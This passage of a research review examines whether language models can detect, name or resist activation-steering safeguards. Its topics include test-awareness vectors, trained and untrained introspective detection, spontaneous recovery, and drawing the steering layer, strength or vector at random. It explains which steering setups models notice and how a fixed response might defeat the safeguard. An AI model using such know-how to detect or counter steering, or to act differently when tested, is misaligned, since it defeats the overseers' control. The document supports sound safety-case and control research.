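Fonseca Rivera and Africa also looked at how Gemma turns so many different vectors into the same report. They took the difference between the steered and unsteered activations at each layer after the injection, and measured its cosine similarity with the average difference at the final layer. For 18 concepts outside the training set, the similarity was about 0.2 at layer 28, where they added the vector. It rose steadily to about 0.75 at layer 41, the last, because the model's own layers had rotated the different vectors towards the same direction.

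This rotation is regular enough to predict. The researchers fitted a single linear formula with a constant term to 140 concepts and used it to predict the final-layer difference for 28 others. The predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true differences, compared with 0.44 for a formula that could only rescale the original vector. The researchers then added the predicted difference at the last layer, skipping the layers in between. The model's probability of reporting a detection was 0.503, almost the same as under ordinary steering (0.502). Adding the original vector at the last layer gave a probability of only 0.326, about the same as adding noise.

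This finding is serious for a developer who draws from many secret vectors. The draw may hide which vector is in use but not that one is in use, because a single late signal can indicate any vector in the family. The original Gemma rotates vectors in a similarly regular way, but not towards the direction that triggers a report, so training seems to have redirected an existing process.

The training lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on grade-school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. When the researchers scaled the weight changes down to 90%, Gemma still detected every vector in that test, and its scores rose to 58.0% and 33.2%. The Qwen models' scores fell less. Researchers trained these models specifically to detect steering, so the results show what a model can learn, not what an ordinary production model already does.

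### Models without training for detection

Some production models can detect steering without special training, though not reliably. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.1, by telling each one that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asking whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without a vector, no production model claimed to detect an injected thought.

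The model succeeded only if it said that it detected something and named the concept, both before the concept had appeared in its own answer. The 20% therefore understates how often the model had some sign of steering. Detection worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, as in the experiments with trained models. The model didn't report vectors that were too weak, and it became absorbed in the concept or wrote nonsense when they were too strong.

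Other tests by Lindsey are closer to how Anthropic uses steering. Anthropic inhibits its test-awareness vectors, and Lindsey found that, at a suitable strength, the negatives of concept vectors were about as noticeable as the originals. The model reported random vectors only when they were much longer, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials.

When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the vector. Opus 4.1 is now several generations old. It and Opus 4 were the most capable models in the study and the best at the task, although capability and performance were only weakly linked among the other models.

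*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ability in two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. With 500 concept vectors, Gemma's detection rate was 10.8% at a strength of 2 and 39% at a strength of 4, with no false alarms. The rate varied widely by concept and was 97% for trees and 0% for monuments, so a developer with several secret vectors can't assume they are equally well hidden.

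The ability to detect steering comes from ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that stage, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced the change in another model, OLMo, whose training stages are all public. The ability appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, a standard method that doesn't involve steering. Training on good answers alone did not produce it. A developer can therefore leave every mention of steering out of the training data and still produce a model that detects it.

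Inside Gemma, the researchers found a route from vector to report that resembles the one in *Steering Awareness*, with many vectors leading to one signal. Gemma had not been trained for detection. Hundreds of thousands of latents in the layers just after the injection each respond to a few directions. These early latents suppress a much smaller set of later latents, which by default push the model towards answering "no". Different vectors activate different early latents but suppress many of the same later ones.

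Standard tests also miss much of the model's ability to detect steering. When Macar and colleagues suppressed its tendency to refuse requests, detection at a strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A vector trained to bring out the ability raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. An assessor who only asks the model directly whether it is being steered may therefore measure its readiness to report steering and greatly underestimate its ability to detect steering.

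### When a "yes" means nothing

A positive answer can be as misleading as a negative one. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors to Llama 3.1 8B while it processed a sentence, then asked it whether it had detected an injected thought. After they corrected for the model's usual tendency to answer "no", its accuracy reached 97.3% for vectors added at the first layer and the highest strength.

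They then added the same vectors and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift towards "yes" was almost exactly the same size as before, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all combinations of layer and strength. The vectors made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, so its apparent success was no evidence that it had detected them.

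Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. In Qwen, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on factual questions, but a shift of up to 25.8 points on questions that tend to confuse the model. In some conditions, the shift on these confusing questions was larger than the shift on the question about injection. General bias therefore explains the result in Llama 3.1 8B but not the best results in the other models, so any new claim about detection needs the same control.

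Hahami and colleagues also set tasks that a model cannot pass just by tending to answer "yes". In one, they added a vector to two sentences at different strengths and asked which sentence had the stronger one. They swapped the strengths in a second run to cancel out any preference for the first or second sentence. The model answered correctly up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did better when the strengths were further apart (3 and 7 rather than 3 and 5). In another task, they added a vector to one of ten sentences, and the model picked the correct one up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

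Both abilities depended on adding the vector in the first few layers. The 83% result came from layer 3 and the 88% result from layer 2, and the model did no better than chance when the vector was added more than about a third of the way through. Hahami and colleagues think that adding the vector late leaves the model too few layers to pass the information along and turn it into an answer. They also found that the altered activations drift back towards their normal values in later layers.

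These results appear to contradict the studies in which middle or later layers were best, probably partly because the studies added the vector at different tokens. Hahami and colleagues added it only to the sentence in question, so the model had to carry the information forward to its answer. Lindsey kept adding it throughout the answer, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa added it at the last token of the prompt, right before the answer. A safeguard that steers every token is more like Lindsey's method.

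### Which directions a model can monitor

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the location task. A prompt listed ten words, and the researchers added a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word, or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written. A general bias towards "yes" could not produce the right label.

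The three open-weight models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, found the correct word in 44%, 54% and 66% of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, also reported an injection in more than a third of the trials that had none.

These results come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy in preliminary tests, and added the vectors in the first few layers at three to six times the length of the original activation. Anthropic's vectors for Opus 4.6 were about a tenth of the average activation length, although it steered many tokens instead of one.

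With random directions of the same length, the models' accuracy was between 0% and 7%, and they claimed an injection about as often as they did without one. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was added, and not just to the size of the disturbance. The size of the changes inside the network differed only slightly between concepts that the models located well and concepts that they located badly. How well the model's attention picked up those changes generally differed more.

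A 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues used neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a live measure of it. According to Hahami and colleagues, the model saw labels that depended on how far its own activations lay along a chosen direction. Its success depended on whether the direction had an interpretable meaning and on how much of the normal variation in the activations the direction explained. Only a limited set of directions seems open to this kind of monitoring.

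This is a problem for steering, because a useful steering vector almost always has an interpretable meaning. The role of variation is less clear. According to the signal-to-noise formula, an added vector is harder to detect in a direction where activations vary a lot, but the neurofeedback result suggests that a model can more easily follow normal changes in its own activations along such directions. The two findings are compatible, since monitoring ordinary changes is a different task from noticing an artificial one, but they don't give developers a simple rule for choosing a direction that the model cannot monitor.

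Some researchers doubt that any of this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in 2026 that the behaviour is consistent with general anomaly detection, and asked for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own state. The random-direction results of Zou and colleagues are evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. The dispute makes little difference to a safety case, because the steering is no longer secret once an anomaly signal can influence the output.

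### Detection did not bring resistance

Training made the models in *Steering Awareness* very good at detecting steering vectors and, if anything, easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. In all five, steering produced the wrong answer more often after detection training than before. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B, from 21.2% to 34.8% in Qwen 2.5 32B and from 24.2% to 28.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B, which had the smallest increase. The researchers derived new vectors for each trained model, so a mismatch between old vectors and new weights can't explain these results.

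Some of this increase comes from high strengths. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the targeted wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent under the same steering and gave the targeted wrong answer.

A second test used 100 harmful requests and a vector that pushes a model to comply. At the highest strength, the original Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 19% of the requests and the trained version with 55%. But without steering, the trained version complied with 23%, compared with 1% for the original. The fine-tuning had damaged its safety training, as even light fine-tuning often does. Steering added 18 percentage points in the original model and 32 in the trained one, so the damage does not account for the whole gap.

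Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind a model's report of a steering vector plays no part in correcting the rest of the computation. The model can report the vector while the vector still influences its answer. This is encouraging for steering as a standing safeguard, but the training rewarded the models only for reporting vectors, not for keeping their behaviour unchanged. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained for both would succeed. A safety case can cite these results as evidence that detecting a vector doesn't automatically lead to resisting it, but not as evidence that a model can't do both.

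### Recovery without training

One large model sometimes recovers from steering on its own. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered with a vector for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, said that it had made a mistake, and started again with a better explanation, even though the vector was applied throughout.

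McKenzie and colleagues counted a recovery only if the model openly restarted and its last attempt was better than its first. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers, while the four smaller models stayed below 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Vectors derived from contrasts between texts, rather than from sparse autoencoder latents, gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%.

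Recovery happened only within a narrow range of strengths, because weaker vectors don't push the answer off topic and stronger ones leave the model unable to write a coherent correction. The researchers chose each vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, close to the point where recovery is most likely, so the 3.8% figure is not an average over all usable strengths. It also excludes any recovery that the model did not announce.

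Whether a model restarts its answer depends largely on the text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered answers that had gone off topic and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. A model can therefore detect that something is wrong from its own strange output, without access to its activations, and keeping the vector secret does not prevent this.

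Something beyond the restart also seems to help the model stay on topic. In 447 cases of recovery, the researchers scored the continuation's relevance from 0 to 100. Under steering, continuations averaged 8.7 with no helpful text before them and 30.4 after a supplied passage of on-topic text. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. The restart may provide a better context than ordinary on-topic text, or it may involve internal processes that counteract the vector. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

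This kind of resistance can increase. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stay on topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

These figures are only a loose guide to how a safety vector would behave. A vector for body positions produces off-topic text, so both the model and the judge can easily detect the error. A vector that makes a model more cautious, or less aware of a test, may produce no such obvious sign. McKenzie and colleagues did not test that kind of steering and call it an important open case.

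### Which parts of a draw models have detected

Most of the studies test whether a model can tell that a vector is present, or which concept it represents. For strength, they test only whether a model can compare two strengths. None of the experiments asked a model to name the layer. The "location" in the tests by Hahami and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues is a place in the text, which is not part of the draw if the developer steers every token. In nearly all these results, the vectors stood for ordinary concepts such as bread or justice, and the researchers asked the model directly.

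| What the model has to tell | Without training for detection | With training for detection |
|---|---|---|
| That a vector is present | Lindsey: about 20% in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, counting only answers that also named the concept. Macar and colleagues: 39% in Gemma 3 27B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues: 39.9% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with an explanatory document | Fonseca Rivera and Africa: 43–96% in seven models |
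| Which vector | Lindsey: the same 20%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues: up to 1.66 of 3.17 bits in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, read from a late layer | Fonseca Rivera and Africa: 29–78% in seven models |
| Which layer | Not tested | Not tested |
| Which strength | Hahami and colleagues: up to 83% for the stronger of two vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, early layers only. Exact strength not tested | Not tested |
| Which place in the text | Hahami and colleagues: up to 88% among ten sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, early layers only. Zou and colleagues: 44–66% among ten words in three models, early layers and selected concepts | Not tested |

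## Drawing the layer and the strength at random

The detection experiments did not test whether models could name the layer or the exact strength, and these may be easier to keep secret than the vector. But layers and strengths differ greatly in how well they steer, so a random draw will sometimes pick one that steers poorly.

### Setting up a random layer draw

To draw the layer at random, a developer first computes a separate vector at each layer from the same contrastive pairs. The vectors then need scaling because activations are longer at some layers than at others, so an addition that is strong at one layer may be weak at another. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Selective Steering* that activation length in Qwen2.5-7B grows quickly in the early layers, settles in the middle and rises sharply near the output. The developer can correct for this by setting the strength as a fraction of each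 layer's average activation length.

The developer then tests every layer and rules out those where steering fails or spoils the text. When a conversation starts, the software picks one of the remaining layers at random and adds that layer's vector at every token until the conversation ends.

The testing step can remove much of the secret. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and storm, tried 28 layers at eight strengths each, from 5% to 50% of the layer's activation length. Of these 224 combinations, only eight were good enough to keep. A uniform draw from all 224 would have been worth 7.8 bits, and one from the remaining eight is worth 3. (The project's software picks among the eight to suit the text, not at random.)

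The layers that pass such tests also tend to be the ones an outsider would guess. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares steering defences on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and injects every vector at layer 14, a setting from an earlier paper on one of the seven. That layer falls in the middle third of the network, where refusal-related directions are concentrated in all seven models. In a model with 32 layers, the middle third has about 11, so an outsider who guesses only among those is right one time in 11 instead of one in 32.

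Some safeguards steer every layer, so there is no layer to choose at random. *AdaSteer* (2025), a defence against harmful requests, does this at every token. It calculates the strengths from the position of the prompt's activations, so they vary between prompts but follow a fixed rule. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, such a rule is part of the system, which attackers are assumed to know, so it can't serve as a key.

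### How a vector travels to later layers

Basic calculus gives an estimate of how a vector added at one layer travels to later ones. Let *f*_ℓ(*h*_ℓ) be the update that layer ℓ computes from the activation *h*_ℓ. Without steering, the next layer receives

*h*_{ℓ+1} = *h*_ℓ + *f*_ℓ(*h*_ℓ)

Now the developer adds a change Δ_ℓ = α*v* before layer ℓ. The next layer receives *h*_ℓ + Δ_ℓ + *f*_ℓ(*h*_ℓ + Δ_ℓ). If the change is small, the update shifts roughly in proportion to it:

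*f*_ℓ(*h*_ℓ + Δ_ℓ) ≈ *f*_ℓ(*h*_ℓ) + *J*_ℓ Δ_ℓ

The matrix *J*_ℓ, called the Jacobian, records how much each number in the update changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Subtracting the unsteered activation from the steered one leaves

Δ_{ℓ+1} ≈ (*I* + *J*_ℓ) Δ_ℓ

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The *I* comes from the running sum, which carries the original change forward, and *J*_ℓ adds the layer's reaction to it. Repeating the step up to a later layer *m* gives a product:

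Δ_m ≈ (*I* + *J*_{m−1}) ⋯ (*I* + *J*_ℓ) Δ_ℓ

*ROCKET* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, uses the same product. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calculates the single-layer matrices exactly for models such as Llama, from 1,000 samples at each of 32 layers. But it passes only one token at a time through each layer, so its matrices omit the tokens' influence on one another. In a full account, *h* would stand for the activations of all tokens together.

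Steering the toy model from the first section with *v* = (2, −1, 0) at α = −0.5 produces the initial change Δ = (−1, 0.5, 0). Suppose the layer's Jacobian adds 0.2 times the second number to the first, and 0.3 times the first number to the third. Then *J*Δ = (0.1, 0, −0.3), and the change at the next layer is (−0.9, 0.5, −0.3). Its cosine similarity with the original change is 0.96. If the next two layers have the same Jacobian, the similarity falls to 0.85 and then to 0.72.

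If a developer added nothing at the first layer and (−0.9, 0.5, −0.3) at the second, all later layers would have nearly the same activations as after the first-layer injection. In this sense, every early injection has a near-equivalent later one, so a response that works on the later change would not depend on where the vector was added.

The equivalence is accurate only for small changes, but a steering vector has to be large enough to alter behaviour. The Jacobian also depends on the activations, so the equivalent later vector differs from prompt to prompt. An averaged Jacobian may still be good enough for some purposes. *J-CoT* (2026) uses averaged Jacobians to build a separate dictionary of directions for each layer, then carries a state from one layer to another by rebuilding it from the second layer's dictionary.

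### Does an early vector turn into a later one?

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly and found that the change a steering vector makes stays fairly consistent through later layers but doesn't turn into the vector that a developer would use there. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time for better mathematical reasoning, each at a different layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors at most layers improved the model's reasoning, and many recovered a large part of the gain from retraining the whole model. The researchers suspected that an early vector might become a "virtual" later vector that acts on the same mechanism.

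They measured the change that each vector caused at every later layer. In Qwen, one layer after the injection, the change pointed in almost the same direction for all inputs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. The similarity then fell gradually but stayed above 0.3, and rose again in the late layers. A single fixed vector could therefore approximate the change well one layer later, but less well after many layers.

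The change was nearly perpendicular to the vectors Sinii and colleagues had trained at the later layers. Perpendicular vectors can still produce the same behaviour, so they also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, requiring each to be perpendicular to the original one. Neither performed as well as the original. They concluded that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

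This helps a developer who draws the layer at random, because changing the layer seems to change more than where the vector enters the network. But the differences shrink towards the end of the network. At Qwen's final layer, the average changes caused by vectors from all layers except the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. They formed two clusters, layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26. The vector at the last layer, 27, had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain.

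The benefit of keeping the layer secret depends on where in the network a model could respond to the steering. In the earlier example with 480 draws, a fixed response works in 1% of conversations if each layer needs its own response, and in 12.5% if one response covers all 12 layers. If the layers fall into two equal clusters that each need their own response, a fixed response works in about 6%.

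The clusters in Qwen make the two higher figures plausible, as does the shared late signal that Gemma developed when researchers trained it to detect steering. But similar changes at the last layer don't prove that one response would work against all of them. Also, Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors to improve performance in mathematics and did not study resistance. Until someone tests resistance across layers, a cautious safety case would not count the random layer as a secret.

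### What random layers cost in effectiveness

Two studies compared their own methods of choosing layers with random choice, and their results look very different. Dang and Ngo found that steering random layers hardly worked. Their method rotates activations towards a chosen direction without changing their length, instead of adding a vector. It steers only the layers where two contrasting groups of prompts lie on opposite sides of that direction.

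They measured control as the share of 104 test requests on which steering overrode the model's trained refusals, as judged by an automatic classifier.

| Layers steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| First half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| All layers | 30.8% | 54.8% | 27.9% |
| Selected layers | 74.0% | 84.6% | 68.3% |

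A random half of the layers should include about half of the selected ones. If the effect were proportional to their number, the figures in the random rows would be about 35–40%, but the models still refused almost every time. Steering all layers worked much better, even though it included every unsuitable layer, so random choice apparently failed mainly because it missed suitable layers. However, steering all layers also damaged the text, causing more repetition and fragments of other languages.

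In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) often found only a small gap between steering at a random layer and steering at a selected one. They steered five models towards six traits, such as conscientiousness, and measured the average probability that the model gave to the answer matching the trait. Their own method scores a layer by how widely the differences within its contrastive pairs are spread, without running the steered model. The table compares one random layer with the best of the selection methods they tried.

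| Model | No steering | One random layer | Best selected layer | Share of the best gain kept by the random layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 53% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 83.4% | 42% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 71.8% | none |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 51% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 57% |

Steering at a random layer scored between 0.3 and 7.9 percentage points below steering at the best selected layer. The smallest gaps are weak evidence that a random layer works well, because in Qwen 7B and 32B even the best layer added less than one point. In four of the models, the random layer gave only about half of the best layer's gain, and in Qwen 3B it did slightly worse than no steering. When three layers were steered at once, the gap in Qwen 3B grew to 18 points (61.6% for random layers, 79.7% for selected ones), and the random layers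 again left the model below its unsteered score.

Differences in method explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Nguyen and colleagues drew random layers only from the middle third of the network, which left out most of the layers likely to fail. They gave each layer its own vector and used the same strength everywhere. Dang and Ngo drew from the whole network and used one shared direction for all layers. They also tuned the amount of rotation for their selected layers and kept that setting for the random ones, which puts random layers at a disadvantage.

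The outcomes also differ, because a weak push can raise an average probability, but an override counts only if the whole answer changes. Suppose steering at a good layer raises the probability of the desired behaviour from 10% to 80%, and steering at a random layer raises it to 40%. Measured by average probability, the random layer achieves almost half the gain. But if the model always gives its most likely answer, as in Dang and Ngo's tests, only steering at the good layer changes its answer.

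A standing safeguard would resemble Nguyen and colleagues' set-up in one respect, because a sensible developer would leave out unsuitable layers and derive a vector for each of the rest. But a safety case depends on the number of harmful acts, which either happen or don't, so Dang and Ngo's measure is closer to what an assessor needs. Neither study tested a safeguard against a model's own misbehaviour.

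Neither study shows how much results vary between random draws. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the random seed, so they did not repeat the draw, and Dang and Ngo report a single result for each model. Results for individual traits suggest that chance matters. In Llama 8B, the random layer did better than every selection method on one trait, scoring 89.4%, but left conscientiousness slightly below its unsteered score. A developer would therefore have to measure every layer in the pool.

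### The usable range of strengths

A random strength has to fall between the point where steering begins to change behaviour and the point where the output stops making sense. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why more strength doesn't always mean more of the intended effect. They analyse a simplified language model in which steering multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

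*e*^(α*M*)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *M* measures how typical the token is of the target behaviour, based on how much more likely it is after the positive prompts than after the negative ones.

Suppose a vector pushes a model towards refusing, and there are three possible first words. The first begins an ordinary answer and has a probability of 90%, the second begins a well-explained refusal and has 9%, and the third is "sorry", with 1%. Let *M* be 0, 2 and 3 for these words. The second word's probability rises to 38% at α = 1 and 50% at α = 2, but drops to 31% at α = 3 and 14% at α = 4, where "sorry" reaches 86%. If the same thing happens at every token, the model writes little except "sorry".

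Most tokens follow this curve: they rise, peak and then fall. Only those with the highest *M* keep rising, until they dominate the output. In the theory, tokens unrelated to the target reach their peak at lower strengths than related ones, which leaves a range of strengths where the target is favoured and the output is still varied. The peak's position depends on the context, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models.

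The width of the usable range of strengths varies between models and tasks. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found a broad range in Llama 3.2 1B. On two reasoning tests, accuracy changed smoothly with strength and was higher than without steering over much of the range from 0 to 0.5, although it began to decline near 0.5. This leaves some room to draw the strength at random, at least in a very small model.

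*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows how a collapse in output can mislead an assessor. In a test of five strengths on Qwen3.5-27B, the measured effect was low under weak steering, because little changed, and low again under strong steering, because the output had collapsed into repeated markers or almost no text. A safeguard tested in this way could appear very reliable at high strengths, because nonsense is harmless. An assessor therefore needs to know how many answers were usable, as well as how many were harmful.

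A safeguard that makes a model more cautious can cause problems while the text is still fluent. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) lists false refusals at high strengths and sensitivity to the choice of layer among the known problems of steering as a defence. A company that cannot accept many false refusals has an even narrower range of strengths to draw from.

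### Does the range narrow in larger models?

An informal experiment suggests that the usable range of strengths shrinks as models grow, which would leave little room for a random strength in the models where safeguards matter most. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a post on an online forum, describes the experiment, which its author had Claude run on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). A vector made from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara was meant to make them answer "owl".

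At each strength, the author recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model failed. The usable range was the set of strengths that produced the wrong answer without damaging coding too much. Smaller models had a wider range. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so they had no usable range. The author tested only the three smaller models on two further questions, about geography and a planet, and again found a narrower range in the larger of these.

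One reader of the post objected that the test used the simplest form of steering, and that better vectors might still work on larger models. Another recommended testing more layers and more varied questions. This reader had tried a different method, which works through the structure of the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters and had seen no clear limit. A third suggested that Google's safety training might have made its open models harder to steer, which the author considers unlikely.

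The author accepts some of this criticism and suspects that planting a specific false fact is unusually hard, perhaps because large models store facts redundantly across many layers. The belief that a conversation is a test is vaguer and may be easier to change. The author worries more about the difference between small and large models than about the failure in the large ones.

The evidence is weak because the result for the larger models rests on one question and one pair of words. The post also acknowledges that steering seems to work on current Claude models. But Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the upper limit matters in large models too. A developer can't assume that a range measured on a small model will apply to a larger one.

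### Strengths that work without detection

The need to avoid detection may limit the strength of a vector more than the need to keep the output coherent, because stronger vectors are generally easier for the model to notice until its output breaks down. A prototype tool for testing Gemma 3 27B searches a grid of layers and strengths for settings that change the output, keep it coherent and go undetected. A second model scores how strongly the steered concept appears in the text. To measure detection, the tool starts the steered model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, then checks whether the model names the right concept.

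Whether such settings exist depends on the concept. For "silk", the tool found a setting at layer 29 with an effect of 48% and no correct identifications. For "garlic", the model identified the concept more than 90% of the time at almost every setting with an effect above 30%. The results cover only three concepts and have large margins of error. Qwen3-32B named the right concept once in 14,040 trials, but steering also had little effect on it, so the low count may reflect a problem with the set-up.

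A search like this can help a developer rule out settings that a model openly recognises. But a detection rate of zero is no evidence that the draw is secret, because the tool relies on the model's answers. The developer would at least need to repeat the measurement on new prompts with a different method, preferably one that examines the model's internal activations.

The search also leaves fewer settings to draw from. If a vector has only one setting that is effective, coherent and hard to detect, a developer who requires all three can randomise only the vector.

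### The price of a random strength

Drawing the strength at random lowers the average effect whenever some strengths in the draw work less well than the best one. Suppose a safeguard prevents 20% of harmful acts at strength 1, 75% at strength 2, 90% at strength 3 and 60% at strength 4, where the output begins to break down. A uniform draw from all four strengths prevents

(20 + 75 + 90 + 60) / 4 = 61.25%

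compared with 90% for a fixed strength of 3. The share of harmful acts that get through rises from 10% to almost 39%. In return, the developer gets a secret worth 2 bits.

A narrower draw costs less and hides less:

| Strengths in the draw | Harmful acts prevented | Harmful acts that get through | Value of the secret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 0 bits |
| 2 and 3 | 82.5% | 17.5% | 1 bit |
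| 2, 3 and 4 | 75% | 25% | 1.6 bits |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 61% | 39% | 2 bits |

These figures are for a model that does not use the information it has about the strength, so they show only the loss caused by the random draw.

The average also doesn't show how weak the safeguard is at its weakest draw. If the developer draws a strength for each conversation, a quarter of conversations run at strength 1, where the safeguard prevents only one harmful act in five. Over ten conversations, the chance that at least one runs at strength 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If a harm matters even when it happens once, the developer should remove strength 1 from the draw, although that strength may also be the hardest to detect.

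Drawing the layer at random as well makes an unsuitable strength more likely if the developer draws the two independently, because a strength that suits one layer may be too weak or too strong at another. It is safer to draw from a list of tested pairs, like the eight that remained from the 224 in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, but this leaves few pairs to choose from.

In the worked example, the wide draw is better than the fixed strength of 3 only if a model that knows the fixed strength could reduce the safeguard's effect from 90% to below 61%, and the random draw would prevent this. If knowing the strength doesn't help the model, the fixed strength is better.

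## Using an ensemble of steering vectors

If only a few layers and strengths are usable, a developer can still try to vary the vector itself. An ensemble of steering vectors is a set of vectors intended to have the same effect on behaviour. The software can draw one at random for each conversation, or add several at once with random weights.

At a single layer, adding several vectors amounts to adding one. With weights *w*₁ to *w*_m, the activation becomes

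*h* + α(*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_m*v*_m)

and the sum in brackets is itself a steering vector. If the weights are fixed, the sum is fixed too and can't serve as a key. Vectors added at different layers don't combine so simply, because the layers in between react to the first vector before the second arrives.

Either way, the developer hopes that a response to one vector won't work against the rest. In the earlier example with eight vectors, a fixed response that covers one vector works in 12.5% of conversations, and one that covers all eight works every time.

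### Building a pool

The simplest way to get more vectors is to write more sets of contrastive prompts, as Anthropic did for its tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine contrastive strategies on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model with high evaluation awareness.

The same work suggests that vectors with similar labels can act on different parts of the computation. The researchers fine-tuned a model to behave differently in tests, then separated the difference between "test" and "deployment" into directions for recognising the situation and directions for choosing an action. Steering with a recognition direction made the model behave more as it does in tests, without mentioning tests proportionally more often. A pool with both kinds of direction might be harder for the model to resist with a single response.

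A developer can also vary how it extracts vectors, for example by using sparse autoencoder latents alongside contrastive vectors, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can also train a vector directly to produce the desired behaviour. *Interim Research Report Mechanisms of Awareness* did this for behaviour involving safe and risky choices in Gemma 3. The trained vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector the researchers obtained by fine-tuning a small add-on to the model's weights.

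The easiest method is to take one working vector and add a different random component to it each time. This gives an unlimited supply of vectors, and a mathematical result seems to show that they would all work equally well.

### Why different vectors can have the same effect

The result comes from Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, and concerns the logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Let *J* be the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits, whereas the Jacobians in the previous section covered one layer each. For a small strength α, steering with *v* changes the logits by about α*Jv*.

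Now suppose there is a vector *n* for which *Jn* = 0. Then

*J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv* + *Jn* = *Jv*

so *v* and *v* + *n* have the same first-order effect on the output. The same is true if *n* is multiplied by any number. All the vectors with *Jn* = 0 together form the null space of *J*. If the activation has *d* numbers and can move the logits in *r* independent ways, the null space has *d* − *r* dimensions.

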